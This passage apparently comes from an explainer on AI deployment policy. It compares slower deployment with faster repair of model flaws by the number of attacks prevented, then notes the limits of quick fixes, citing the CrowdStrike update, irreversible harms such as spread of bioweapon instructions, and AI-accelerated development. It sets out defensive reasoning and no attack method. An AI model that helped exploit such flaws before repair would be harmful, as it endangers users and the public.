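| No change | 5 days | 30 days | 640 |
| Slower deployment | 10 days | 30 days | 80 |
| Faster repair | 5 days | 15 days | 80 |

Both measures prevent the same number of attacks, but faster repair would still work if a rival released a similar model without delay. Faster repair also gives honest users the new model sooner.

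Responding quickly can itself be dangerous, as when CrowdStrike sent a faulty security update to all its customers at once. A quick response also can't help with irreversible harm, such as the spread of instructions for a biological weapon. And if AI keeps speeding up its own development, the response would have to keep getting faster too. For example, if the number of affected companies doubled every two and a half days, engineers would have to repair the flaw in seven and a half days to hold the number at 80.
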